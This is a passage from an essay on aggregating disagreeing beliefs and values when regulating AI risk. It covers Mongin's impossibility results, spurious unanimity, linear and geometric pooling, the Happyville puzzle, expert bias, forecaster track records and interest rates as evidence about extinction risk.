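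In a larger society, the proof requires that each person care about something that leaves everyone else indifferent, and private consumption probably meets this condition. Everyone with any weight must then share the planner's p, so the "dictator" may be several people who agree on p. In the earlier licence vote, Ada and Ben could both have weight because they both put p at 10%, but Cora, who put it at 1%, could not. Mongin also finds societies of three or more in which a genuine compromise exists, because some members' beliefs or values are combinations of other members'. A government could not rely on being in one of these special cases.

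### Whether a richer account of uncertainty helps

The proof assumes that a given result is worth the same to a person whether or not a catastrophe has happened, which is often false. Money is of little use to someone who expects to be dead, and insurance economists routinely let utility depend on the state of the world.

If utilities can depend on the state in any way, the impossibility disappears. The planner can add up the citizens' expected utilities, which in the deployment example gives 0.09 + 2 = 2.09, so the planner approves, as everyone else does. But this planner no longer has an identifiable belief about catastrophe. The catastrophe contributes −4.9 to the total, which could be a 5% chance of losing 98 or a 49% chance of losing 10, and the planner's ranking is the same either way. Mongin writes that "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox". An agency that worked this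 way could say which policy it favoured but not how dangerous it thought the technology was.

Mongin therefore tries an intermediate theory, in which an analyst asks people what they would choose if they held some stipulated probability, infers their utilities from the answers, and then infers their actual beliefs. People may find such questions hard to understand. Even with the answers, forms of dictatorship return, though only for particular events. One citizen's beliefs could govern some events while another's values governed others. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991), in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, likewise find that two people can reach a compromise only under very restrictive conditions.

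The general theorem applies less clearly to extinction than to a catastrophe with survivors. Its proof relied on a benefit that one citizen could enjoy after the catastrophe and the other would not care about, and after extinction there is nobody to receive it. The planner who averages still goes wrong in the deployment example, because the arithmetic is the same whether the −90 stands for extinction or for something less.

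People could instead give a range of probabilities. Someone unsure about AI might say that p lies between 1% and 15%, and favour a policy only if it does better at every probability in that range. Danan and colleagues (2016) found that, with such preferences, the planner's range must lie inside the range of every citizen who has any weight. If group 1 says 1% to 15% and group 2 says 10% to 50%, the planner can give weight to both by using probabilities between 10% and 15%. If the ranges do not overlap, the planner has to give someone no weight.

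But most people find some probabilities in their range more plausible than others. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows for this by attaching a number c(p) to each probability p, which is zero for the probabilities a person finds most plausible and larger for less plausible ones. The person considers one policy at least as good as another if, at every p, its expected utility plus c(p) is at least as high as the other's expected utility. A high c(p) makes this test easier to pass, so a far-fetched probability seldom prevents a policy from passing.

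Nakamura proves that, under the Pareto principle, the planner's c(p) must be at least as large as each citizen's c(p) multiplied by that citizen's weight. The planner's c(p) must be zero at whichever probability the planner finds most plausible, so every citizen with positive weight must also have a c(p) of zero at that probability. In the last example the ranges overlap, but if group 1 finds 3% most plausible and group 2 finds 30%, the planner still has to give one group zero weight. The same would be true if their best guesses were 3% and 3.1%.

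The escape works for people who consider a whole range of beliefs equally plausible, provided that their ranges overlap. It does not apply to forecasters who give one best estimate, as most of those surveyed on AI do. The condition also fits the betting example, since Nakamura points out that in related models a shared most plausible belief allows a society to reach an efficient outcome without bets between its members. However, a planner who reasons with ranges will be unable to rank many pairs of policies. With graded plausibility, the planner may even prefer one policy to a second and the second to a third without preferring the first to the third.

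### What a government may still do

The theorems apply to a planner who must choose policies by expected utility while respecting every unanimous preference. They don't stop an agency from combining its experts' probabilities to publish an estimate of p. Mongin's 1995 paper shows that if the agency must agree whenever all its experts consider one event at least as likely as another, and events can be divided finely enough, then its probabilities must be a weighted combination of theirs. The theorems become an obstacle when someone multiplies that estimate by separately averaged values to choose a policy.

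The theorems also take the disagreement as fixed. Metschl recounts that Harsanyi believed rational people with the same information would hold the same beliefs. If so, sharing information would eventually make his theorem apply again. That may happen in the long run, but the sceptics and worried forecasters who debated AI risk in 2023 hardly moved towards each other, and a legislature considering a licence cannot wait until they do.

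A group can still vote. In the deployment example, everyone would vote to approve the model, and no one would be a dictator. But a legislature that votes cannot be sure that its decisions will fit together as if one person with one p had made them. Voting also has its own impossibility theorem, proved by Kenneth Arrow, which concerns how a group's ranking of two options depends on opinions about other options.

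Bargaining also means giving up the expected-utility premise. A reader's comment on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about a proposed AI that would act on humanity's combined wishes, gives an example. One party wants the universe turned into paperclips, the other wants staples, and each has a 30% chance of winning if they fight. A coin toss would give each a 50% chance, so both prefer it to fighting. Handing the universe to either party for certain would leave the other worse off than a fight would. A group that wants neither party to end up worse off than under a fight must therefore rank the coin toss above both of its possible results. No expected-utility maximiser can do that, because the value of a gamble lies between the values of its outcomes, yet many people would still think the coin toss fair.

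Mongin would, with reservations, give up the premise that the Pareto principle applies to uncertain prospects. The planner would then average beliefs and values separately, and defer to unanimous opinion only about how good the outcomes are. Some economists defend this by arguing that agreement like that in the deployment example is spurious unanimity, since the two groups say yes for contradictory reasons. A government that followed this advice would refuse the deployment and have to explain to both groups why their agreement did not count.

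## Agreement for incompatible reasons and the rules built to handle it

The best explanation that government could give is Mongin's (2015) argument, in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, against giving weight to spurious unanimity. The paper dates from 1997, and most later attempts to repair the Pareto principle respond to it.

### Why the agreement may not count

Mongin imagines a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a richer neighbour that has modernised fast. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to end a way of life they would be glad to lose. The rest love that way of life and expect the bridge only to make it a little more convenient. Everyone wants the bridge, and an international organisation would pay for it. Mongin thinks the organisation should not treat this unanimity as a reason to build it.

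Anyone who ranks policies for a whole society needs reasons for the ranking. Mongin denies that a bare preference is a reason, since it may express only a taste. A planner who defers to individuals must therefore look at their reasons. When those conflict, the planner has to decide who is right, and the Pareto principle doesn't help with that. The planner may still conclude that one group is right and build the bridge, so spurious agreement is not an argument against building it.

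*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares two trades with the same algebra. In one, a person who prefers apples swaps a banana for an apple with someone who prefers bananas. In the other, two people bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, because one puts the probability at two-thirds and the other at one-third. All four people expect to gain, but only the bet requires at least one person to be mistaken, because the two probabilities cannot both be right.

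In the deployment example, both groups want to launch the model. Group 1 puts p at 1% and values a safe launch at +1 and a catastrophe at −90, while group 2 puts p at 40% and values them at +10 and −10. Whether their agreement is spurious depends on how closely we compare their reasons. Mongin tries out a narrower Pareto principle that applies only when people rank both the outcomes and the probabilities alike. It applies here because both groups prefer a safe launch to the status quo and the status quo to a catastrophe, and both think a safe launch is more likely than a catastrophe. But Mongin also counts the actual numbers among a person's reasons, and these conflict, because group 1 would oppose the launch if it accepted group 2's 40%.

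### The charge of paternalism

A government that refuses the launch overrides the considered choice of every citizen. A critic could object that people who may choose their own fruit may also act on their own forecasts. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler acknowledge this objection but do not share it. They find it least convincing for a pension fund, which risks other people's savings. The citizens in the deployment example would be risking their own lives, so the objection is stronger in their case.

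One answer is that each citizen is also risking other people's lives. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, start from the libertarian rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others, and judge the harm by the beliefs of the person who causes it. By group 2's own estimate of p, the launch gives group 2 an expected gain of 2 and group 1 an expected loss of 35.4. Group 2 can defend the launch only on the grounds that group 1 consented, and it must think that group 1 did so by mistake.

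Mongin also distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate because the people make them. A unanimous vote to launch could bind a government even if it gave an analyst no evidence that launching was wise.

Other economists doubt that anyone can identify spurious agreement reliably. An observer cannot infer a unique probability from a person's choices when that person's utilities depend on the state of the world, and so cannot be sure that two people's beliefs conflict. Pivato and Tchouante (2022) report in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that this is one reason Darrell Duffie and Yves Sprumont reject attempts to weaken the Pareto principle. Sprumont keeps the full principle and accepts that society's choices no longer maximise expected utility.

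### Judging by expectations or by outcomes

An ex ante evaluation judges a policy by each person's own expectations before anyone knows how things will turn out. In the deployment example these are +0.09 and +2, so the launch goes ahead. An ex post evaluation gives people's views authority only over how good each outcome would be. The planner adds up their utilities for each outcome and weights the totals by a single adopted probability. A safe launch is worth 1 + 10 = 11 in total and a catastrophe −100, so the launch is worthwhile if

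11(1 − p) − 100p > 0

This holds when p is below 11/111, or about 9.9%.

Mongin complains that the economists who favour ex post evaluation do not say where the planner's p should come from. Critics of the approach raise a deeper objection, that no outcome is ever final, and Mongin finds it powerful. Group 2's +10 for a safe launch presumably sums up a forecast about jobs, medicine and much else, and citizens may disagree about that forecast as much as they do about p. An ex post planner who accepts the +10 is therefore still relying on an uncertain expectation.

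People can also agree for conflicting reasons when nobody is uncertain. In another version of the bridge story, everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but each wants its favoured effect enough to accept the unwanted one. An ex post planner would defer to them, although Mongin thinks their agreement is as spurious as before.

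### Pareto only where probabilities are agreed

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the problem with two gentlemen who plan a duel. Each gives winning a utility of 1, backing out 0 and dying −5, so each wants to fight if he is more than five-sixths sure of winning. Both are at least 85% sure. If they had similar beliefs, they would not fight.

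Their repair applies the Pareto principle only to lotteries, which they define as options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be indifferent too. They prove that a planner who maximises expected utility satisfies this requirement if and only if the planner's utilities are a weighted sum of the citizens' utilities and the planner's probabilities are a weighted sum of the citizens' probabilities, with the probability weights adding up to one. The full Pareto principle rules out combining utilities and probabilities separately in this way.

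The groups disagree about p, so the deployment is not a lottery in this sense, and the condition does not require the planner to respect their agreement. The theorem doesn't determine the decision either, because it leaves the weights open. With equal weights, p is 20.5% and the planner refuses. If group 2's belief had less than about 23% of the weight, p would fall below 9.9% and the planner would approve. The planner would also approve if p stayed at 20.5% but group 1's utilities had less than about a quarter of the weight.

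Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, reach a similar position with a "belief-proof" Pareto condition, which limits unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable. They prove that this condition is equivalent to averaging beliefs and utilities separately. These averages can favour either launching or refusing, depending on the weights, so the condition does not settle the deployment decision either.

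Further axioms could fix the weights and give a definite answer. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, uses six, including equal treatment of all citizens, to derive a simple average of beliefs and a sum of utilities, with each person's utilities rescaled to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. If a safe launch and a catastrophe are the best and worst outcomes for both groups, the status quo scores 90/91, or about 0.99, for group 1 and 0.5 for group 2, a total of 1.49. The launch has a 79.5% chance of scoring 2, for an expected total of 1.59, so the planner approves it even with p at 20.5%. Rescaling reverses the decision because it ignores the possibility that group 1's −90 measures a greater loss than group 2's −10. A government would need to defend the rescaling before relying on the result.

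Agreement about a probability can be spurious too. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, imagines people who all expect Brexit to harm the British economy. Some think government advisers predicted harm and were right, while others think the advisers denied it and were wrong. The restricted condition would treat this as solid agreement. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), the published version of Pivato and Tchouante's paper, adds that the condition can force society to follow a preference that everyone would drop if they shared their private information.

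### One shared belief, or every mixture

The no-betting criterion in the 2014 paper by Gilboa and colleagues is more permissive. It ranks one option above another if everyone affected prefers it on their own beliefs and there is at least one probability that would still make all of them prefer it if they shared it. Nobody has to actually hold that probability. An inventor who gives her start-up a 90% chance of success and an investor who gives it 30% can therefore share the venture, because both would still gain if 90% were correct.

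The deployment passes because both groups would gain at any p below 1/91, or about 1.1%, and group 1's own estimate of 1% is in that range. The bet described earlier, in which group 1 would pay four units after a disaster and receive one unit otherwise, fails. Group 1 gains from it only if p is below 20% and group 2 only if p is above 20%, so no single belief could justify it to both.

This criterion is practical in that a regulator can apply the second test without finding out what anyone believes. But decisions about AI can pass this test far too easily. A p of zero counts as a shared belief, so the test will never block a launch that everyone would welcome if it were sure to be safe. Gilboa and colleagues notice a related problem. If an analyst adds to the model a state of the world in which an option brings everybody eternal bliss, any unanimous preference for that option passes, even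 if everyone thinks bliss impossible. Some people do expect something close to bliss from superintelligence, so people could also dispute which states belong in the model.

The criterion may also be a poor fit for this kind of decision. Gilboa and colleagues designed it for voluntary trades. For choices that a country must make for everybody at once, such as whether to use nuclear power or go to war, they point instead to the averaging in the 2004 paper. Licensing a frontier model looks more like the decision about nuclear power. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, have since argued that the definition may be too narrow for people who do not hold precise probabilities.

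Brunnermeier and colleagues require much more than one favourable belief. In their example, two economists bet $100 on what fills a pillow. Each is 90% sure of winning, but they must cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner has to replace it for $50, so each expects to gain $35. Whoever wins, the two of them together lose $50. The no-betting criterion does not endorse this bet, but it does not condemn it either, since both men want it. Brunnermeier and colleagues do condemn it, because they treat every weighted average of people's beliefs as reasonable and rank one option above another when its total utility is at least as high under all of those beliefs and higher under at least one.

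For the deployment, the reasonable beliefs are all the values of p from 1% to 40%. The launch raises total utility if p is below 9.9% and lowers it if p is above, so there is no verdict. There would be one if new evidence moved both groups' estimates to the same side of 9.9%. Until then, the advice is to avoid intervening in the market. That would leave a developer free to launch wherever the law does not already require a licence, so the advice is less neutral than it sounds.

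A second version of their criterion avoids adding up utilities, but its result depends on whether one group can compensate the other. An option is efficient if, at every reasonable p, no feasible alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. If the government can only launch or refuse, the launch is efficient, because group 2 would lose from a refusal at every p up to 40%. Refusing is not efficient, because both groups would gain from a launch if p were 1%, so the advice would be to launch. But if group 1 could compensate group 2 for a refusal, unit for unit, both could do better without the launch at any p above 9.9%, and the criterion would again give no verdict.

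### Pooling beliefs as evidence arrives

In the earlier calculation, averaging the groups' probabilities (linear pooling) gave 20.5%, which led to refusal, while taking the geometric mean of their odds (geometric pooling) gave about 7.6%, which led to approval. The two methods also respond differently to new evidence.

Suppose the model then passes a safety test, and both groups think a safe model is 2.5 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. Each group divides its odds of catastrophe by 2.5, using Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence.

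| | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1% | 0.4% |
| Group 2 | 40% | 21.1% |
| Linear pool, revised after pooling | 20.5% | 9.4% |
| Linear pool of the revised beliefs | 20.5% | 10.7% |
| Geometric pool, in either order | 7.6% | 3.2% |

With linear pooling, an agency that updates its own 20.5% estimate on the test result arrives at 9.4% and approves the launch. If it instead asks the groups again and averages their new answers, it gets 10.7% and refuses, even though nobody disagrees about the test. A developer could exploit this by choosing when to publish the result. Geometric pooling gives the same answer whether the agency updates before or after pooling.

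Dietrich proves that this advantage is decisive under fairly weak assumptions. The group must maximise expected utility and revise its preferences by Bayes' rule when everyone learns something. Its preferences must change continuously with those of its members. It must also respect unanimous indifference, but only when the members share all their beliefs, which removes every kind of spurious agreement. Only one family of rules satisfies these requirements. The group adds up its members' utilities with fixed weights. It gives each state of the world s a probability proportional to

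P₁(s)^w₁ × P₂(s)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(s)^wₙ

where the P's are the members' probabilities and the w's are weights that add up to one. The theorem does not cover cases with only two states, such as catastrophe and no catastrophe. There, learning an event means learning which state is true, and linear pooling copes with that as well. Combining each of those states with passing or failing the test makes four states, so the theorem does apply to the example.

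Dietrich suspects that if the group also had to satisfy the restricted Pareto condition of 2004, the impossibility would return and the group would have to copy one member's beliefs.

Geometric pooling has a serious weakness of its own, because the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the possibilities. Suppose we split "no catastrophe" into slow and fast progress, which everyone values equally. Group 1 gives slow progress 89% and fast progress 10%, while group 2 gives them 10% and 50%. Neither group has changed its estimate of catastrophe, yet the pooled p rises from 7.6% to 10.8%, which is enough to turn approval into refusal. Linear pooling still gives 20.5%. Dietrich replies that people tend to revise their estimates anyway when someone draws their attention to new scenarios, so linear pooling is less stable in practice than it appears.

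Another problem with geometric pooling is that if one person with any weight puts p at exactly zero, the group's p becomes zero. Any one of the seven forecasters who answered zero in the 2022 tournament would have had this effect. An agency that expects a stream of test results still has good reason to prefer geometric pooling, provided that it fixes its list of scenarios beforehand and does not accept zeros.

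Neither method works well when people hold private information. Mongin shows this with an urn that contains a few white balls and many black ones, say one white ball in ten. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them, counting zero as even. Someone who drew white will answer 10%, because the other person must also have drawn white for the number to be even. If both answer 10%, either method of pooling gives 10%. But only someone who drew white would give that answer, so the observer can be certain that they drew two white balls, which is an even number.

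The problem disappears if the two hear each other's answers and reconsider. Mongin still treats the problem as a reason to reject even the narrower Pareto principle that the deployment satisfied, because a planner who followed that principle and maximised expected utility would have to accept unanimous probability judgements. For AI, the example is a reason to let forecasters exchange evidence before anyone pools their forecasts, especially if some of them work inside the companies.

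### A catastrophe with no track record

Pivato and Tchouante think that one theorem should not settle both what society values and what it believes, because values are a matter of ethics and beliefs a matter of evidence. They look for uncertain events to which people assign nearly the same probabilities even when they disagree about everything important. For example, forecasters may expect very different weather tomorrow, but almost all of them will give a probability close to one half that the hundredth decimal digit of the temperature is even. They call this almost-objective uncertainty, and formalize it with a sequence of ever finer divisions of the possible states, along which everyone's probabilities approach the same values.

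They apply the Pareto principle only to preferences about such events. That is enough to prove that society's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and the result covers many people without precise probabilities. It does not restrict society's beliefs. In the deployment example, it would justify adding up the utilities but not weighting them equally, and the government would have to get its p by other means.

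| Rule | What it requires | Result for the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Full Pareto principle | Everyone wants the launch on their own beliefs | Launch |
| Restricted Pareto | As above, with agreed probabilities | No verdict |
| Belief-proof Pareto | Unanimity limited to reasonable beliefs | No verdict |
| Almost-objective Pareto | Unanimity about events with nearly agreed probabilities | No verdict until someone supplies p |
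| No-betting | Everyone wants the launch, and some shared p would justify it | Launch |
| Every mixture of beliefs | Higher total utility at every p from 1% to 40% | No verdict |
| Linear pooling | Higher total utility at a p of 20.5% | Refuse |
| Linear pooling, rescaled utilities | Higher rescaled total at a p of 20.5% | Launch |
| Geometric pooling | Higher total utility at a p of 7.6% | Launch |

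The more cautious rules work better for familiar risks. Brunnermeier and colleagues consider motorists who agree on the average accident rate, though each expects accidents to happen to other people. Their criterion can assess a seat-belt law because it allows only beliefs that match the agreed average. A single AI catastrophe has no such average, so the restricted Pareto condition is also of little use there.

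The no-betting criterion gives the same answer however dangerous the launch is, as long as everyone wants to go ahead. That leaves the pooling rules, which require a value for p. If the government gives both groups' utilities equal weight without rescaling them, its decision depends on whether the pooled value is above or below 9.9%. That value depends on whose estimates the government pools and how it combines them.

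## Whose probabilities should count: the public, experts, forecasters or markets

*Trouble in Happyville* (Portney 1992), the classic puzzle about whose beliefs a regulator should use, imagines a town of 1,000 adults with a higher cancer rate than average. Every resident suspects a natural contaminant in the drinking water and would pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The town's Director of Environmental Protection has asked the world's ten best risk assessors to test the substance. All ten, including several who work for a campaign against environmental cancer, find no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses. The director has explained this repeatedly and well, but the residents distrust all government officials and are still frightened. Portney asks readers whether the yearly benefit of removing the contaminant would be $1 million, nothing, or something in between.

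### What the clean-up is worth

The populist answer is $1 million, because economists normally measure a benefit by what people will pay for it, and here 1,000 people would each pay $1,000. Law & Liberty's *Can Behavioral Economics Justify the Unbound Regulator?* defends a related view, in which cost-benefit analysis tests whether regulators are serving the public faithfully. On that view, an agency that uses force against citizens cannot justify itself by claiming that they don't know what is good for them.

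The technocratic answer is zero, because the treatment would prevent no cancers. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) takes this side in *The Laws of Fear*, arguing that actual risk matters most.

Portney then supposed that a company had put the contaminant there and the residents sued. Would someone who answered $1 million also make the company pay $1 million a year in damages? The residents' belief is the same as before, but now somebody else would pay. The populist answer is easier to accept when frightened people are spending their own money. An AI licence is more like the lawsuit, since much of its burden would fall on developers and on people who want faster progress and are not afraid.

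Some answers fall between these two. Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, treats well-being as depending on both actual and perceived danger, because fear is unpleasant in itself. Johansson-Stenman (2003), in *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?*, argued earlier that policy should serve people's expected welfare rather than their preferences, which sometimes means overruling them. Part of each resident's $1,000 is for preventing cancers that the treatment would not prevent, and part is for relief from worry. If relief accounts for $200 of it, the benefit is $200,000 a year. *Behavioral Economics and Regulatory Analysis* suggests that explaining the risk is sometimes a better response to fear than putting a price on it, but the director has already tried explaining.

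*Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) compares a populist director, who maximises welfare according to the residents' beliefs, with a paternalist one, who relies on their own beliefs. The paternalist may also build the plant, because residents change their behaviour in response to regulation. Suppose each resident spends $400 a year on bottled water and the plant would cost them $300 a year each. If the plant persuaded everyone to go back to tap water, it would save the town $100,000 a year without preventing any illness. Similarly, a government that thought AI safe might have reason to license a medical system if the licence persuaded people to use it when they would otherwise refuse. But it would do harm if the government were wrong and the licence made people careless.

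### When the public is less afraid than the experts

In the reverse case, the assessors find that the contaminant gives each resident a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying each year, while the residents think it is harmless and would pay nothing to remove it. At $10 million per statistical life, preventing the one expected death a year is worth $10 million, but on the populist view it is worth nothing. Someone who accepted wasteful spending in Happyville may be less willing to accept preventable deaths there.

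The public underrates some risks. Ann Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* describes a 1987 US Environmental Protection Agency study in which experts ranked indoor radon, a radioactive gas, at or near the top of 31 environmental problems. In polls from about the same time, the public ranked indoor air pollution much lower and worried most about chemical waste and water pollution.

People who underrate or overrate a danger take too few or too many precautions, and either mistake can change what a regulator should do. *Regulating an agent with different beliefs* finds that in many situations the change depends on how far the public's beliefs are from the regulator's, not on which of them thinks the danger is greater. The paper also identifies conditions under which a wider gap always means the regulator should do less, so even a regulator who is sure of the facts cannot simply add regulation whenever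 the public is wrong.

LEAP's public panel was less worried about AI than the experts, but the YouGov poll found widespread fear, so it is unclear which way the public errs, if it errs at all. A government that wanted to follow public opinion would first have to decide which survey to rely on.

It would also give companies a reason to influence that opinion. *Manufacturing doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2018) models a benevolent government that maximises welfare as citizens perceive it, and an industry that can pay for reports showing that its activity is harmless. In an earlier version, citizens mistakenly give these reports the same credence as independent science. The industry spends more on the reports as scientists become more convinced of the harm, and stops when the evidence becomes too strong. The populist rule is therefore least reliable while scientists are gathering evidence against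 a product, which is when the government most needs to know the risk.

### Whether public fears are errors or values

Sunstein developed the technocratic view in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. He attributed much public anxiety to bounded rationality, the limits on people's ability to process information. For instance, people judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example of it. He proposed giving more power over risk to expert agencies that use cost-benefit analysis and are insulated from politics.

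Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, replied that people form beliefs about risk that fit their idea of a good society, a tendency they called cultural cognition. Whether someone finds guns dangerous or safe, for example, tends to depend on whether they dislike or admire the individualism that guns represent. This would explain why fights over nuclear power or gun control are mostly between parts of the public rather than between the public and experts. In *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), Kahan granted that scientists may know more about the size of a risk, but said that they have "no special competence to say what vision of society" the law should express.

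Sunstein answered that cultural cognition is mostly a product of bounded rationality. He wrote that officials should not neglect people's values, but that it is "hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact". Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, responded that a real commitment to democracy forbids dismissing public perceptions in this way.

If the conflicts came from lazy thinking, as Sunstein's diagnosis holds, the people most inclined to reason carefully should agree more with experts and with each other. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) reports that over ten years Kahan and colleagues found the opposite. The most reflective people were the most polarised about climate change, fracking and concealed handguns, apparently because they used their reasoning to defend their own side. This counts against Sunstein's diagnosis. It is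 weaker evidence against his remedy, since two groups that disagree about whether the climate is warming cannot both be right, however carefully they reason.

Some answers about risk are plainly mistakes. *Behavioral Economics and Regulatory Analysis* notes that people often offer the same sum for risk reductions of different sizes, probably because they misread the probabilities. A change of wording lowered the public's median estimate of existential risk by a factor of 750,000, and it is hard to believe that their values changed as much. But a respondent who calls AI very likely to destroy humanity may also be objecting to a future in which a few companies decide how everyone lives. A government that used this answer as a probability and also included the objection in its utilities would count the objection twice. If it discarded the answer as an error, it might not count the objection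 at all. It would do better to ask people separately what they expect to happen and what they would object to.

Kahan also saw some merit in Sunstein's programme, because a liberal state should not take sides between ways of life and the dry language of costs and benefits may keep cultural conflict out of the law. But he was "very uncertain and ambivalent" about whether this was a good enough reason to adopt it.

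### Experts, their interests and their shared evidence

The experts in Happyville are easy to trust because all ten assessors agree, including some whose employer campaigns against such hazards, and they have a test that could have found harm. AI researchers' estimates of p run from almost zero to almost one, and nobody has a comparable test for the long-run effects of a system more capable than any yet built. Pollak (1996) argues in *Government Risk Regulation* that even ordinary risk assessment cannot be very scientific, because too little is known. Officials fill the gaps with conventions and experts with professional judgement, both of which reflect views about policy and cultural values as well as science.

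Experts on AI risk may also have chosen the field because they were already worried. Suppose half of all AI researchers put p at 10% and half at 1%, an average of 5.5%. If the worried half are three times as likely to take up safety research, the average among safety researchers will be 7.75%, though no one has learned anything new. If worried researchers avoid jobs at AI companies, the average among researchers there will be below 5.5%. A government can reduce this bias by sampling a whole profession, as the 2023 survey of AI authors tried to do, but many of those authors did not specialise in AI risk.

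A speaker's financial interests affect how much others can learn from a statement. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a company scientist says it is safe. The scientist would certainly call a safe model safe. If the regulator believes the scientist would also say this about nine in ten dangerous models, the probability of danger falls only to about 9%. If the regulator believes the scientist would say it about only two in ten, it falls to about 2%. Happyville's residents may be reasoning the same way about their officials, and if so, their refusal to listen need not be irrational.

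A regulator can't correct for a forecaster's interests without knowing which way they bias the forecast. Employees with shares in an AI company gain from light regulation, so when Anthropic's Evan Hubinger warns about AI, he is probably speaking against his financial interest. But a large company can also gain from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. David Sacks makes this complaint about Amodei's plan. Talk of great danger also implies that the product is very powerful. Researchers outside the companies may depend on donors who are worried about AI, or on grants from the companies. Excluding everyone with an interest would remove many of the people who have worked with unreleased models, so it seems better to require them to disclose their interests and to publish their estimates separately.

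Agreement among experts is worth less when they rely on the same evidence. If n equally accurate experts make errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred experts are worth about two. AI researchers read many of the same papers and test many of the same models, so a large survey may contain much less information than its size suggests.

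The overlap between experts' evidence can change the probability a group should settle on, as well as how confident it should be in that probability. Suppose two experts each start with a 1% probability that the world is dangerous, then see evidence ten times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one. Each now says about 9%. If they saw the same evidence, the group should also say 9%. If they saw independent evidence, the group should combine it and say about 50%. An agency that collects only the experts' probabilities cannot tell these cases apart, so it also has to ask for their reasons.

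### Forecasters and the limits of a track record

Judging people by their past forecasts avoids having to judge their motives. A simple rule multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to what then happened. Suppose two forecasters start with equal weight and answer ten questions, one giving 80% to every correct answer and the other 60%. The first then has about 18 times the weight of the second, because (0.8/0.6)^10 is about 17.8, and so holds about 95% of the total.

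This works because there were several questions and all of them were settled. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. After a year without a catastrophe, the rule multiplies their weights by 0.99 and 0.999. If they started with equal weights, ten such years would shift the ratio only to about 48:52, and it would take about 250 for the more optimistic forecaster to have ten times the other's weight. If the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to update the weights afterwards, so any record people could consult would favour the optimist even if the pessimist was right.

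Superforecasters have mostly earned their reputations on questions that resolved within months or a few years. Some of their skills may carry over to AI risk, such as looking for comparable past cases and revising estimates promptly. But frequent feedback on elections or oil prices does not train forecasters to distinguish a probability of 0.1% from one of 1%, and there are no past AI takeovers to use for comparison. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave much lower estimates of catastrophe than the AI experts did. Their records are a reason to take those estimates seriously, but do not show that they are better than the experts' estimates.

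A government could use track records to decide whose estimates count more on part of the problem. The probability of catastrophe from very capable AI is the probability that such AI arrives by a certain date, multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if it does. Forecasters with a good record of predicting AI progress deserve extra weight on the arrival date. If they put the chance of arrival at 40%, and estimates of the danger after arrival run from 1% to 30%, the probability of catastrophe still ranges from 0.4% to 12%. The remaining disagreement is about how dangerous the technology is, which no one has a track record of predicting.

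*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI forecasters took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AI forecasters can answer far more questions than people can, so they build up a record faster, but like human forecasters they have no past AI catastrophes to learn from.

### What interest rates can reveal

Markets reward people for being right and need no committee to choose the participants, but a direct bet on human extinction from AI would not work. A contract that paid $1,000 if AI killed everyone would be worthless to the buyer, and the seller would never have to pay out, so its price would be close to zero whatever people believed.

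A loan avoids part of this problem because the borrower receives the money before any catastrophe. Suppose Ada would lend $100 for ten years without interest if she were sure that the world would survive. If the probability of extinction in that time is p, she needs a repayment of $100/(1 − p) to break even, since money is no use to her after extinction. She needs $111, or about 1.1% interest a year, if p is 10%, and $101, or about 0.1% a year, if p is 1%.

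*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies this idea to the whole economy. People have less reason to save if they fear extinction or, as the Ramsey rule implies, if they expect AI to make them rich. In either case, lenders demand a higher real (after-inflation) interest rate. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) argues that even US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection to AI, should therefore respond to beliefs about it.

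In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues observed that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly wrong. Someone who already thinks investors are wrong has no reason to change their mind because rates are low.

Interest rates are more informative about extreme predictions than about moderate ones. If investors gave extinction a 70% chance within three years, a lender would need $333 back for every $100 lent, a return of almost 50% a year. Real yields on British government bonds are about 2%, so investors as a group don't expect that. But a 10% chance of extinction spread over 50 years would raise the rate by only about 0.2 percentage points, and a 1% chance by about 0.02. Such small effects would be very hard to separate from everything else that moves bond prices, so those prices are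 not much help in choosing between Ada's p and Cora's.

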